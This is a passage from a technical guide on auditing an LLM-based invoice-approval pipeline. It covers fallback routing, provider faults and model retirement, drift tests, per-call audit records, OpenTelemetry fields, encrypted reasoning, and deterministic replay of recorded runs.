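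A fallback can change the model for a single request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, safety classifiers on most current Claude models can decline a request, and API customers can configure a retry on another model. In Anthropic's Claude apps, this fallback is on by default. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, and harmless security and life-science work sometimes triggers them. An invoice for penetration testing or laboratory reagents could therefore trigger a fallback. The fallback model would then tend to judge invoices from the same few suppliers, while the requested model judged the rest.

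The `model` field in the response contains the name of the model that produced the answer. A `fallback` block in the content marks the point where one model took over from another. The `usage.iterations` list has an entry for each attempt, and an entry of type `fallback_message` means that a fallback model ran.

| What happened | Model field | Fallback block | Entries in usage.iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
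| The requested model answered | Requested model | None | No fallback_message |
| The requested model declined and another answered | Fallback model | Present | One message entry for the requested model, then a fallback_message |
| The API sent a later turn of that conversation straight to the fallback model | Fallback model | None | A fallback_message, with no entry for the requested model |

The last case is what Anthropic calls sticky routing, where the API may send further requests in the same conversation directly to the fallback model that answered, for about an hour after the fallback. Code that looks only for the fallback block will miss these requests. Comparing the model field with the requested name catches them, provided the company sent a full identifier and not an alias. Inspect, a model evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, stores both names whenever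 a fallback model answers.

In the simplest setup, Anthropic chooses the fallback model according to the type of refusal. It does not publish this routing for each model, and its recommendations can change. A customer can instead name up to three fallback models, which is the better choice for payments. The customer also has to handle requests that every model refuses. The API returns these as successful responses with the stop reason "refusal", and the content is empty if the refusal came before any output. The pipeline's code must not replace a refusal with a default verdict.

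### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse, although customers sent the same model names throughout the episode. By late August the complaints were frequent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation, which found three separate faults. Anthropic said in its September postmortem that infrastructure bugs alone were responsible, and that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load.

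The first fault was a routing error. From August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take million-token inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change to load balancing sent more traffic to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was sticky here too, so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there. The share was much lower for customers who bought Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

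The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English question might get an answer with a Thai word in the middle. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third bug had a longer history. Claude's next-token probabilities use 16-bit numbers, but the TPU compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to run faster. Steps that should have identified the same token as the most probable sometimes identified different ones, and the most probable token dropped out of consideration. Anthropic's engineers noticed this at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a different bug in a fast approximate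 method of finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The same prompt could therefore succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behavior changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too.

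Anthropic fixed the routing logic on September 4, thirty days after that fault began, and finished the rollout on its own platform and Vertex AI on September 16. Its usual evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random variation. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

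Anthropic gave percentages only for the routing error. If the invoice company had been using Sonnet 4 that month, a rate of 0.8% would have meant about 80 misrouted invoices a night. In a daily check of 200 test prompts, an average of 1.6 would have been misrouted, and on one day in five none would have been (0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20). Some misrouted prompts would also have given the right verdict, so a customer could hardly have detected the fault in its first three weeks. At 16%, about 32 of the 200 prompts would have gone to the wrong servers, and the check might well have caught the fault. Even with the postmortem, an investigator looking at one disputed invoice from August 10 knows only that it had about a 1 in 125 chance of being misrouted.

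### Retirement and the end of re-execution

A call can be re-run only while the provider still serves the model version that answered it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* both set minimum notice periods for retiring models, though OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Google's recent notice periods have been shorter, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of Google's announcements.

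| Provider | Notice | What happens to requests afterwards | Recent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialized variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | They fail | The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 shuts down on December 11, 2026 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public models | They fail with a 404 error | Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended on November 30, 2026, after notice on September 30 |
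| Google | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro; 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon | For these models, Google routes them to a different model | Gemini 2.5 Pro requests have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1, 2026 |

Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude on Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version it manages, so a company that buys Claude through either service cannot rely on Anthropic's schedule.

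Google used to turn retired models off completely and remove their endpoints, according to a late-2025 version of its *Gemini deprecations*. Rerouting requests to another model keeps a customer's pipeline running, but it is worse for an auditor. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro approved an invoice in November, and the auditor sends the same request again on December 2 but gets an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the answer is "hold", she may conclude that the old model was inconsistent, even though her request never reached it. With a 404 error, she would have known that the test was no longer possible.

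Rerouting also means that a version number in a model's name doesn't guarantee a fixed model. Google released gemini-3.7-flash for general use on August 13, 2026, and by October 8 was sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. Gemini 4 Argon came out on October 13, and according to Google's notice on Releasebot, requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, nine weeks later. Plans can also change quickly. On September 18 Google described its 2.5 models as not deprecated and available until further notice, but on November 2 it deprecated two of them.

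A supplier dispute or tax inspection can easily begin after the model has been retired. A company that receives a retirement notice should use the remaining weeks to run its disputed, borderline and largest invoices through the old model many times and keep the answers. This preserves some evidence of how often the model gave different answers for the same invoice, though it won't cover other invoices that are questioned later.

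Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Until then, customers cannot send requests to those models. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number it serves.

The invoice company has an easier task if it uses a model with open weights, because it has to preserve only the model it used. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up about 140 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. The company can store a content hash with the file to check later that the weights are the same, and rent GPUs when an investigation needs them. Reproducing the exact tokens would also require the same serving setup, but even without it the company can run the same weights years later to get a verdict. Customers of a closed model can't count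 on being able to do that. This is a strong reason to choose open weights for decisions that may be disputed after two or three years, if the model is good enough at the job.

### Fixed test prompts and false alarms

Outsiders can also look for drift, a change over time in how a model answers the same requests. The simplest method is to send a fixed set of test prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers with reference answers. The prompts should use the same settings and route as the real invoices and be spread across the nightly run, since a fault like Anthropic's may affect only some servers or some hours.

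Say the company has 200 test invoices. In a baseline run, 97% of the verdicts agree with the reference answers, and a month later 91% do, so the count has fallen from 194 to 182. If the two runs were independent samples, the pooled agreement rate would be 0.94 and the test statistic would be

z = (0.97 − 0.91) / √(0.94 × 0.06 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.5.

With no real change, a difference at least this large would occur about 1% of the time.

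But the samples are not independent, because both runs use the same 200 invoices. The formula treats differences in difficulty between invoices as a source of random difference between the runs, even though the mix of easy and hard invoices is identical. A paired test, usually McNemar's, compares each invoice with itself and uses only those whose result changed. It counts the b invoices that went from agreement to disagreement and the c that went the other way, and computes z = (b − c)/√(b + c). Here b − c must be 12. If no invoice improved, b is 12, c is 0, and z is about 3.5. The baseline had only six disagreements, so at most six invoices can have improved, which would make b 18 and z about 2.4. The exact probabilities are about 0.0005 and 0.02, so the same fall from 97% to 91% can be overwhelming or moderate evidence, depending on how many invoices improved. The paired test also gives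 the company a list of the changed invoices to review.

The reference answers should come from a person or from the majority verdict across many earlier runs. If the company saves the first night's verdicts as the reference, agreement that night is 100% by definition. Agreement on the next run can only be lower, because a few borderline invoices will flip even if the model hasn't changed, and the test will wrongly flag this as drift.

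When nothing has changed, a daily test at the 5% level still gives a false alarm on 5% of days, or about 1.5 times in 30 days. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in that period is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). The company could divide the threshold by 30 and react only to probabilities below about 0.0017. In the example, that would still catch the case with 12 losses and no gains, but not the one with 18 losses and six gains. For most teams, a better compromise is to repeat the test with fresh calls after every alarm. Two independent tests at the 5% level both give false alarms only 0.25% of the time, or about once in 13 months of daily testing.

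Old logs can also serve as test material. During the Claude Code complaints of 2026, Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, InfoQ (2026) reports. She found that the tool had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account did not confirm all her claims, but it closely matched the symptoms she described. Her evidence showed that the tool's behavior had changed and roughly when, but Anthropic needed its internal records to trace the change to a default setting, a caching bug and a line of instructions.

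### Comparing samples, probabilities and tokens

Checking one verdict per prompt discards most of the response. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole samples of text instead. An auditor collects several responses to each prompt from both the service and a trusted reference copy, then measures how similar responses are within each group and between the groups. If both groups come from the same model, responses should be about as similar between the groups as within them. The paper's best test used a simple comparison of strings and about ten samples per prompt. Its median power against a range of alterations was 77.4%, so it typically missed an alteration a little under a quarter of the time. The test found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's released weights.

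The company has no trusted copy of a closed model to compare against, so it has to use responses it collected earlier as the reference. It can then tell whether the model has changed since it collected them, but not whether the provider was serving the advertised model at that time.

Token probabilities are more sensitive because they can move long before a verdict changes. For example, a test invoice might have an average "approve" probability of 0.62 over 20 baseline calls and 0.65 over 20 calls today, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both sets. Under greedy decoding all 40 verdicts are "approve", yet z = 0.03 / (0.02 × √(1/20 + 1/20)) ≈ 4.7. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that requests a single token of output and tests whether the average log probabilities have moved. It could detect one extra step of training,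 at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

The spread has to be measured, because server load alone changes the probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open models in batches of different sizes and recorded how each token's probability varied. The variation was considerable for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. A single alarm threshold for every prompt would therefore be too sensitive for borderline invoices or not sensitive enough for clear ones, so each prompt needs its own baseline, ideally with calls from both busy and quiet hours.

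Customers may not be able to get the probabilities. OpenAI does not support log probabilities on GPT-6 Astra, so this method can't be used with that model. Some decision services return a probability with each verdict, which their customers can track at no extra cost. Without a reported probability, a company has to estimate it by sending the same invoice many times, which is much less precise. With 100 calls and a true probability of 0.62, the standard error is almost 0.05, larger than the whole change in the example.

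A stricter check tests whether the claimed model could have produced the tokens in a recorded response. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the same request with the same sampling seed and compares its choice at each position with the recorded token. An honest server's tokens will differ occasionally, because rounding can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied, but those from a different or heavily compressed model differ more often and by wider margins. For a model compressed to 4 bits per number, 300 output tokens were enough to separate altered from honest responses with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen altered sample scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one more than 99.9% of the time. The false-alarm rate in use would depend on the threshold the verifier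 sets.

One invoice response of about 250 tokens is close to that length, so an auditor with the weights and the seed could in principle test a single night's calls, or even a single payment, long afterward. The invoice company could run this check on an open model that it rents from a hosting service, if the service supports seeds. With Claude or GPT-6 Astra, only the provider has the weights, so an outside auditor would need the provider's cooperation.

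## What to record for each call

The invoice company can't inspect the provider's servers, but it can record its own side of each call. Much of that material exists only while the pipeline is building a request or reading a response, so nobody can collect it after a dispute begins. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need the model version, the prompt templates, the generation settings and the approvals behind the deployment. In many organizations these are scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. Investigators can avoid that search if each call has a single record containing either the material itself or an identifier they can use to find it.

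### A complete invoice record

This invented record covers one invoice on the night of December 1, 2026. The company calls Claude Opus 5.5 directly. All times are in UTC.

| Audit question | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| What did the pipeline ask? | Request | The exact bytes sent, with content hash 9f31… |
| | Template | invoice-check, content hash c07a… |
| | Source documents | Invoice 48213 and supplier record 771 as read at 01:58:00, each with a copy and a content hash |
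| | Tool definitions | Empty list |
| | Settings sent | max_tokens 16,000 |
| | Settings left unset | Effort (default medium), thinking (default adaptive), thinking display (default omitted) |
| Which model answered? | Model requested, model returned | claude-opus-5-5, claude-opus-5-5 |
| What did the model return? | Raw response | The whole response body, with the provider's response ID and content hash 27be… |
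| | Stop reason | end_turn (the model finished normally) |
| | Attempts | First: sent 02:13:20, timed out after 60 seconds, nothing received. Second: sent 02:14:21, answered 02:14:27 |
| What did the pipeline then do? | Parsing result | "approve", found in the response text; no default used |
| | Code version | Commit 4be1d07, with the versions of the parser and client library |
| | Run and parent | Run 2026-12-01, step check-invoice-48213 |
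| | Action | Payment P-90877 for €4,180 released at 02:14:31 |
| Who had authorized it? | Acting for | Service account ap-nightly, on behalf of accounts payable |
| | Approvals | M. Okafor accepted the €5,000 automatic limit on November 3 and this template on November 17; nobody overrode the verdict |

An investigator answers the last audit question, what would have changed the outcome, by testing altered versions of the original request. The question has no field of its own, but answering it requires the request fields to be complete.

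### The request and its settings

Developers usually write a prompt as a template, and code fills in the values for each input, such as an invoice. Storing the template and values separately saves space, but you can't reliably rebuild the original prompt once somebody edits the template or changes the code that combines them. tianpan.co's *Counterfactual Logging* therefore recommends storing the finished prompt byte for byte and identifying the template by a content hash instead of a name, since people reuse names.

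The finished request contains the supplier details that the model read, but it doesn't show their source, so the company also needs a copy of the supplier record as it stood that night. If the pipeline searched a document collection instead, the call record should list each passage with its content hash, along with the versions of the search index and the model that built it. An investigator can then tell whether the document was wrong or the code copied it incorrectly.

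Tool definitions describe the tools a model may call. They are part of the model's input, so rewording one can change which tools the model calls. The invoice pipeline offers no tools, and its record contains an empty list because a missing field could also mean that nobody logged the definitions.

Unset settings are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the company's code. Google Cloud lists a default thinking level of high for Gemini 3 Flash, medium for Gemini 3.5 Flash and minimal for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When Google moved the alias gemini-flash-latest from Gemini 3 Flash to 3.5 Flash in May, a customer who had not set a level would have received both a new model and a lower thinking level without changing any code.

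Some responses include the values the provider applied. OpenAI returns the setting it applied for whether a model can use its reasoning from earlier turns, even if the caller left the choice on automatic. A response posted in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* also lists a temperature and top_p of 1. Keeping the whole response preserves these values with no extra work. For any default that the response doesn't include, the company should log the documented value and the date someone checked it.

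### The response and the action

The stop reason shows why the model stopped writing, which matters most when the answer is empty. Reasoning tokens count toward the output limit, so according to Anthropic, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 with a small limit can stop after the reasoning and before any text. The same can happen with OpenAI's models, and the response then has the status "incomplete". If the company had set a limit of 300 tokens because its answers run to about 250, reasoning about a difficult invoice could use up the limit, and the pipeline would have to handle a response with no verdict.

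The parsing result needs to include both the verdict and how the code obtained it. An "approve" found in the text and an "approve" filled in by default trigger the same payment, but if that payment is wrong, the error has a different cause in each case.

A code version, such as a commit identifier, lets an investigator read the parser that ran that night. The record should also include the client library's version, because libraries often add settings and retry failed requests on their own. The run identifier groups the night's 10,000 calls, and the parent identifier links each call to the step that made it. The parent identifier is hardly needed when each invoice takes one call, but it is necessary for tracing an agent that delegates work to other agents.

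The account that made the call is rarely enough to identify a responsible person, because the whole pipeline runs under one service account. The useful entries are the department the call was made for, the rule that turned "approve" into a payment, and the person who accepted that rule. The payment number connects the call to the bank statement, which the pipeline cannot alter. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of why such outside evidence helps, in which a trading agent's own records show 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

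Ren and colleagues checked research on trading agents for ten kinds of evidence that a reviewer would need. The studies most often recorded the agent's stated reasoning and confidence. Human approvals and outside records were among the least recorded, and no study recorded everything needed to reconstruct one decision. These are research systems, so companies may do better, but the ranking suggests which fields developers are likely to skip. An agent's explanation is easy to save because the model writes it, whereas an approval has to come from another system.

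### Where to capture the record

The company's application code has the best access to business details. It has the invoice number, the template, the parsed verdict and the payment, and it can look up who approved what. But its copy of the request may differ from what the provider received, because other software can change the request on the way.

Many companies send their calls through a gateway, a server that handles accounts, routing and billing for several providers. Vercel offers a gateway and a programming toolkit with a single reasoning option for all Gemini models. If the application sets it to "high", Gemini 3 and later models receive a thinking level, while Gemini 2.5 models receive a token budget. An application log that records "high" therefore doesn't show what the provider received. Gateways can also change responses. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* describes how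 that gateway puts different providers' reasoning into one standard field, so the application logs LiteLLM's version of the response instead of the original.

A gateway can record the exact traffic in both directions, including its own retries, for every team that uses it. It misses calls that bypass it and tools that run on the company's machines. It can't link a response to a resulting payment, such as P-90877, unless the application sends an identifier with the request. A gateway should log each request as it arrived and as it left, because checking the gateway's translation requires both versions.

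The program that runs an agent is often the best place to record its calls, because it sends requests to the model, carries out the tool calls and feeds the results back, so it can log them in order. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a program that logs every model call, tool run, safety decision and delegation as an entry in a tree, with the original task at the root. Over 23 days with a single operator, it produced 24,035 log entries and kept running through 714 model timeouts without manual help. That is one deployment, but it suggests how many failed attempts a log might have to hold. Such a program still can't record changes made by a gateway, or anything that people or other systems do afterwards.

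The invoice company has no agent, so it should record each call in its application and again at the last point before the request leaves its network. A shared call identifier lets an investigator join the two records. If the company calls the provider directly, a small hook in the client library can make the second record by copying each attempt as it goes out.

### Why a summary of a tool's result is not enough

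Counterfactual Logging describes a team that compared a new model with its old one by sending the new model the previous month's requests from its logs. The results on requests involving tools made no sense. The logs held the old model's full replies but only a one-line summary of what each tool had returned, so the new model had less information than the old one had been given.

Suppose the invoice company adds a tool that looks up a supplier's history. For invoice 48213, the tool returns twelve rows, the last of which shows that the supplier changed its bank account the day before. The old model receives all twelve rows and outputs "hold", but the log records only "supplier found, 12 past invoices". Months later, an auditor sends the logged version to a new model, which outputs "approve". She might report that the new model is less reliable, although it never received the row about the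 bank account. Both the model and the input changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Repeating it wouldn't help, because every run would lack the same row.

The reverse problem arises when the pipeline shortens a result before giving it to the model, perhaps to save tokens. Re-execution then has to use the shortened version, because that is what the model received. The company should also keep the original, because the shortening may have caused the error. If the code dropped the row about the bank account, even a perfect model would have missed the change.

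Counterfactual Logging omits the model's response from its list of what to capture for these comparisons. That is right for re-execution, which needs only the inputs, but playback needs the recorded responses. An audit needs a record of both the inputs and the responses.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

A company can take its field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data and has conventions for generative AI. The basic unit is the span, a timed record of one step, and the spans of one run form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* classifies the fields for a model call by how strictly software is required to fill them in.

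| Level | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider |
| Required under stated conditions | Requested model, seed, conversation ID, error type |
| Recommended | Returned model, response ID, stop reasons, temperature, top_p, top_k, token limit, token counts |
| Only if the user opts in | System instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |

The arguments and results of tool calls, which have their own spans, are also opt-in. A company that installs a compliant library and keeps its default settings will therefore log which model it called and how many tokens it used, but not the invoice, the instructions or the answer. In its example code, Greptime (2026), a database company, starts logging calls to OpenAI with one line of Python and warns in a comment below it that prompts and completions need a separate setting.

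OpenTelemetry's default of leaving out prompts makes sense because they are large, often contain personal data, and aren't needed by engineers watching for slow servers. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere under separate access controls and putting a reference to it on the span, which suits an audit well.

Under the conventions, the span for a model call has no standard field for the invoice record's parsed verdict, the payment or the person who approved the rule. Ren and colleagues note similar gaps for trading, such as the intent behind an order. Companies that want to record these details have to define their own fields.

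The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development", which means names can change. Version 1.41.0 added reasoning-token counts and support for streamed responses, according to the monitoring company Datadog (2026). Version 1.42.0 moved all the generative AI conventions to their own repository, as Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June. Libraries that already used version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep their old field names until the user switches, so two services in one company can describe the same call differently.

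Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, compared how popular libraries follow the conventions. Some rename the standard fields, one sends every number as text, and another attaches tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each its own span. A dashboard that queries the wrong field name shows zero and raises no error. Groves, an engineer at Datadog, advises developers to inspect the raw data their software emits rather than rely on its documentation. The invoice company could do this in an afternoon by sending one test invoice and comparing the stored record with its list of fields.

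### What sampling and truncation do

Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money. At 1%, the company would keep about 100 of a night's 10,000 calls. This is enough to estimate the average response time, but a disputed invoice has only a 1% chance of having a record. With ten disputed invoices, there is a 90% chance that none has a record (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Sampling often happens when a span opens, before anyone knows the verdict, so it can't follow a rule such as "keep every approval".

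OpenTelemetry has an optional hook that passes the content of a call to the company's own storage. Libraries that support the hook should run it whether or not the sampler keeps the trace. The company can then sample its performance data and still keep every invoice call, but it should test that its library runs the hook even when the sampler drops the trace.

Truncation can do even more damage. Some teams cut off every field at 4 KB. Each invoice request is about 12 KB and opens with the same instructions. Suppose the instructions take up 9 KB, and the invoice and supplier details take up the remaining 3 KB. The log would then contain 10,000 copies of the start of the instructions and no invoices.

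### What the company cannot record

Current models often reason at length before they answer. An investigator would want to read that reasoning, but none of the three largest providers returns it in full for its current commercial models.

On Claude 5 and later models, as well as Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the API leaves the reasoning text empty by default. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that customers can request a summary written by a different model, but that no setting returns the original. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Customers can store this copy but can't read it, though Anthropic's servers can decrypt it when customers send it back in a later turn. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer isn't a reliable workaround, because several models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, may refuse.

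OpenAI's interface does not return the reasoning text either. It returns the number of reasoning tokens and can supply an encrypted copy of the reasoning for later calls. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, users see reasoning only as summaries. These summaries are not dependable. The forum thread about o3 shows a response with an empty summary, although the developer had asked for a detailed one. JD42 reports in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that one type of summary stopped arriving for GPT-5.2 after working normally for several weeks.

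Google's arrangement is much the same. According to *Gemini가 생각 중*, the Korean edition of its guide to Gemini's reasoning, every reasoning step has an encrypted signature, while the summary is optional and can be empty. *Gemini thinking* points out that in one of Google's two interfaces, the signature can be attached to any part of the response. Code that saves only the answer text would lose the signature.

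Models with open weights are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that whoever runs the open gpt-oss models can see their full reasoning. If the invoice company hosted such a model, it could log all of that reasoning.

The loss is smaller than it seems, because a model's stated reasoning is weak evidence of why it answered as it did. Ren and colleagues treat it as "a claim to test, not a record". The company can get much of the practical benefit by asking the model for a short reason with each verdict, such as the rule that the invoice broke. It would first need to test that the wording doesn't cause refusals. An auditor can then check the reason against the invoice. If the model answers "hold: bank account changed" and the account hasn't changed, she has found an error without knowing how the model arrived at it.

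The record should also include the account that made the call, because encrypted reasoning may not carry over to another account. If an outside auditor uses an unrelated account to resend an agent's conversation with Fable 5.2, Anthropic drops any earlier reasoning and still answers. The model then receives less than it did the first time, even though the auditor's request matches the log exactly. With an optional header, the response lists what Anthropic removed.

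The company can't log the other requests in the server's batch or the provider's internal settings. When a request times out, the company also can't tell from its logs whether the model had written an answer that never arrived.

### How much space the records take

Each call takes up 13 KB in the log, of which 1 KB is output. The nightly 130 MB adds up to about 47 GB a year before compression, which fits easily on an ordinary laptop. According to Counterfactual Logging, logs that include the model's full input are roughly ten times as large as logs of outputs alone, and here the ratio is 13 to 1.

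Storing repeated text once reduces the total considerably. If 9 KB of each request is shared instructions, each call adds only 3 KB of new input and 1 KB of output, or 40 MB a night and about 15 GB a year. Each record refers to the instructions by their content hash. The company should also keep a hash of the whole request so that an investigator who reassembles it can confirm that nothing has changed.

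The remaining fields add about 7 GB a year if they take 2 KB per call. The encrypted reasoning could easily be larger than the visible answer, since a thousand tokens of reasoning is about 4 KB of text before encryption. Scanned invoices would take up most of the space. At 300 KB each, they come to 3 GB a night, or 1.1 TB a year. Even that is modest for a company that pays 10,000 invoices a night, so cost is a poor reason to leave out the text of the calls.

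### Common gaps

Four faults are common enough to check for before an incident.

| Gap | How it shows later | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A retry overwrites the earlier attempt | The record has one answer, but the step took far longer than one call, or the provider billed more tokens than the records add up to | Give each attempt its own entry, including failures |
| The log omits default settings | Verdicts shift on the day of a model or library upgrade, while the logged settings look identical | Log the values in effect, with their source |
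| The log presents a parser's default as the model's decision | The record contains "approve", but the raw response is empty, cut short or a refusal | Log how the code obtained the verdict, next to the raw response |
| Clocks disagree between machines | The payment appears to come before the approval | Synchronize the clocks, log any known offset, and use parent identifiers to establish the order |

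When a retry overwrites an earlier attempt, the record can lose the most important answer. Suppose the model first returns "Hold, because the bank account changed", and the parser rejects it because it expects a single word. The pipeline tries again, gets "approve" and pays. If the record keeps only the second attempt, it shows a clean approval, and nobody can see that the first answer flagged the changed account. A default verdict can mislead in the same way, as it did in Khatchadourian's experiments.

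A clock error can make a legitimate payment look like fraud. If the payment server's clock runs 40 seconds slow, the server will date the release of invoice 48213 to 02:13:51, 36 seconds before the model's answer arrived. An investigator without the parent identifier might conclude somebody released the money by hand. If the provider's response includes a timestamp, as OpenAI's do, she can use it as a third clock for comparison.

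Records can also be missing altogether. OpenTelemetry (2026) warns that an empty dashboard may mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The company knows how many invoices it sent, so it can count the records every morning and look for missing ones. The same daily check can flag verdicts that don't appear in the raw response, payments dated before their approvals, and token totals that don't match the provider's bill.

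## Replaying a recorded run

With a complete record of the night of December 1, the invoice company can use playback to test its own code without any model calls. It can also test the model's behavior by re-execution, but re-execution costs money and may give different answers.

### How playback finds the right answer

During playback, the pipeline runs as usual, but a small piece of software intercepts each model call before it leaves the machine.

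1. It normalizes the request, removing differences that have no meaning, such as the order of fields in a JSON document.
2. It computes a content hash of the normalized request, which serves as the lookup key.
3. It searches the recorded calls for that key.
4. If it finds the key, it returns the stored response, and the pipeline continues as if the model had just answered.
5. If it doesn't find the key, which engineers call a miss, it either stops the run or sends the request to the live model.

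For invoice 48213, the code fills in the template from the saved copies of the invoice and supplier record. If nothing has changed, the request produces the same key as in the recorded run. The lookup returns the stored response, the parser finds "approve", and the code prepares a payment of €4,180. If the lookup found no match, the code would now be building a different request. If the key matched but the parser found "hold", somebody must have changed the parser.

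Strict playback stops on a miss, while permissive playback calls the live model. Auditors should use strict playback, because a permissive run can mix recorded answers with new ones and still finish normally. Bernstein, an orchestrator for AI agents, is strict by default, according to its own *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*. If an operator turns on live calls, Bernstein logs a warning at each miss.

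Tools that record network traffic for software tests offer a similar choice. rOpenSci's *Record modes* describes three modes: "none" returns recorded responses and raises an error for any new request, "new_episodes" records new requests, and "all" never uses the recordings, so a test in that mode is a fresh run.

A replay can also differ from the original run when every request matches a recorded response. If a code change makes the pipeline skip 50 of 10,000 invoices, the other 9,950 requests still match. NovaFabric, the recorder that Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes, therefore also fails a replay that leaves recorded responses unused.

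### What belongs in the key

The key should cover everything in the request that could change the response, including the model identifier, instructions, input, tool definitions, output format and settings. If the key omits any of these, playback can return the answer to a different request without raising an error. *Configuration*, a manual page for the Python traffic recorder VCR.py, shows that by default the tool compares the request method and the parts of the web address but ignores the body, which contains the prompt. All 10,000 invoice requests go to one address, so VCR.py would treat them as identical and could give invoice 48213 another invoice's answer. The company would have to add the body to the comparison.

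Bernstein once built the key for each recorded call from only the model and prompt, so a call recorded at a temperature of 0.7 would have matched the same call at zero. The key now also includes the provider, temperature and token limit. Because of this change, none of the calls in older recordings match any more. Bernstein's instructions are to record those runs again, but an auditor can't do that for a past incident. A company that stores its full requests can recompute the keys whenever the key format changes.

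A key that includes too many fields causes misses even when nothing relevant has changed. Request IDs and trace IDs change on every run and have no effect on the answer, so the key should exclude them. Khatchadourian warns against discarding fields merely to improve the agreement score. The order of JSON fields may not matter, but a changed account number usually does.

Dates are harder. Suppose the template includes the line "Today is December 1, 2026". If the code reads the date from the computer's clock, none of the invoice prompts will match the recorded ones during playback in January. The code should instead take the date from the record during playback, along with any random identifiers used in prompts. Leaving the date out of the key would also restore the matches, but it is a worse solution because the model may need the date to judge whether an invoice is overdue.

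### Repeated and parallel requests

A retry sends the same request again, so it produces the same key. In the earlier example of a lost retry, the parser rejected a wordy "hold" and then accepted "approve". If the store kept only the first response for that key, the parser would reject every attempt during playback until the code gave up. If it kept only the second, the parser would accept "approve" immediately, and the "hold" would never appear. Bernstein keeps a queue of responses for each key and returns them in their recorded order. If the pipeline makes more requests than the recording contains, the extra ones count as misses.

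*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a testing tool that identifies each call by its step name and a count, such as the third call to "agent". The tool detects an extra or missing call, but not two calls in the wrong order. In a pipeline that checks twenty invoices at once, the order of calls can change from run to run, so invoices could receive one another's answers.

A content hash avoids this as long as the requests differ. If a supplier submits the same invoice twice, the two requests may be identical but have received different answers. Adding the step name, such as check-invoice-48213, to the key distinguishes them.

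Agents need a stricter check because each step depends on earlier ones. The tool in *Repair or Resample?* requires both the position in the run and the normalized request to match, and stops if either differs. It also records the order of events, since the dependencies between steps may allow several orders.

### ActiveGraph

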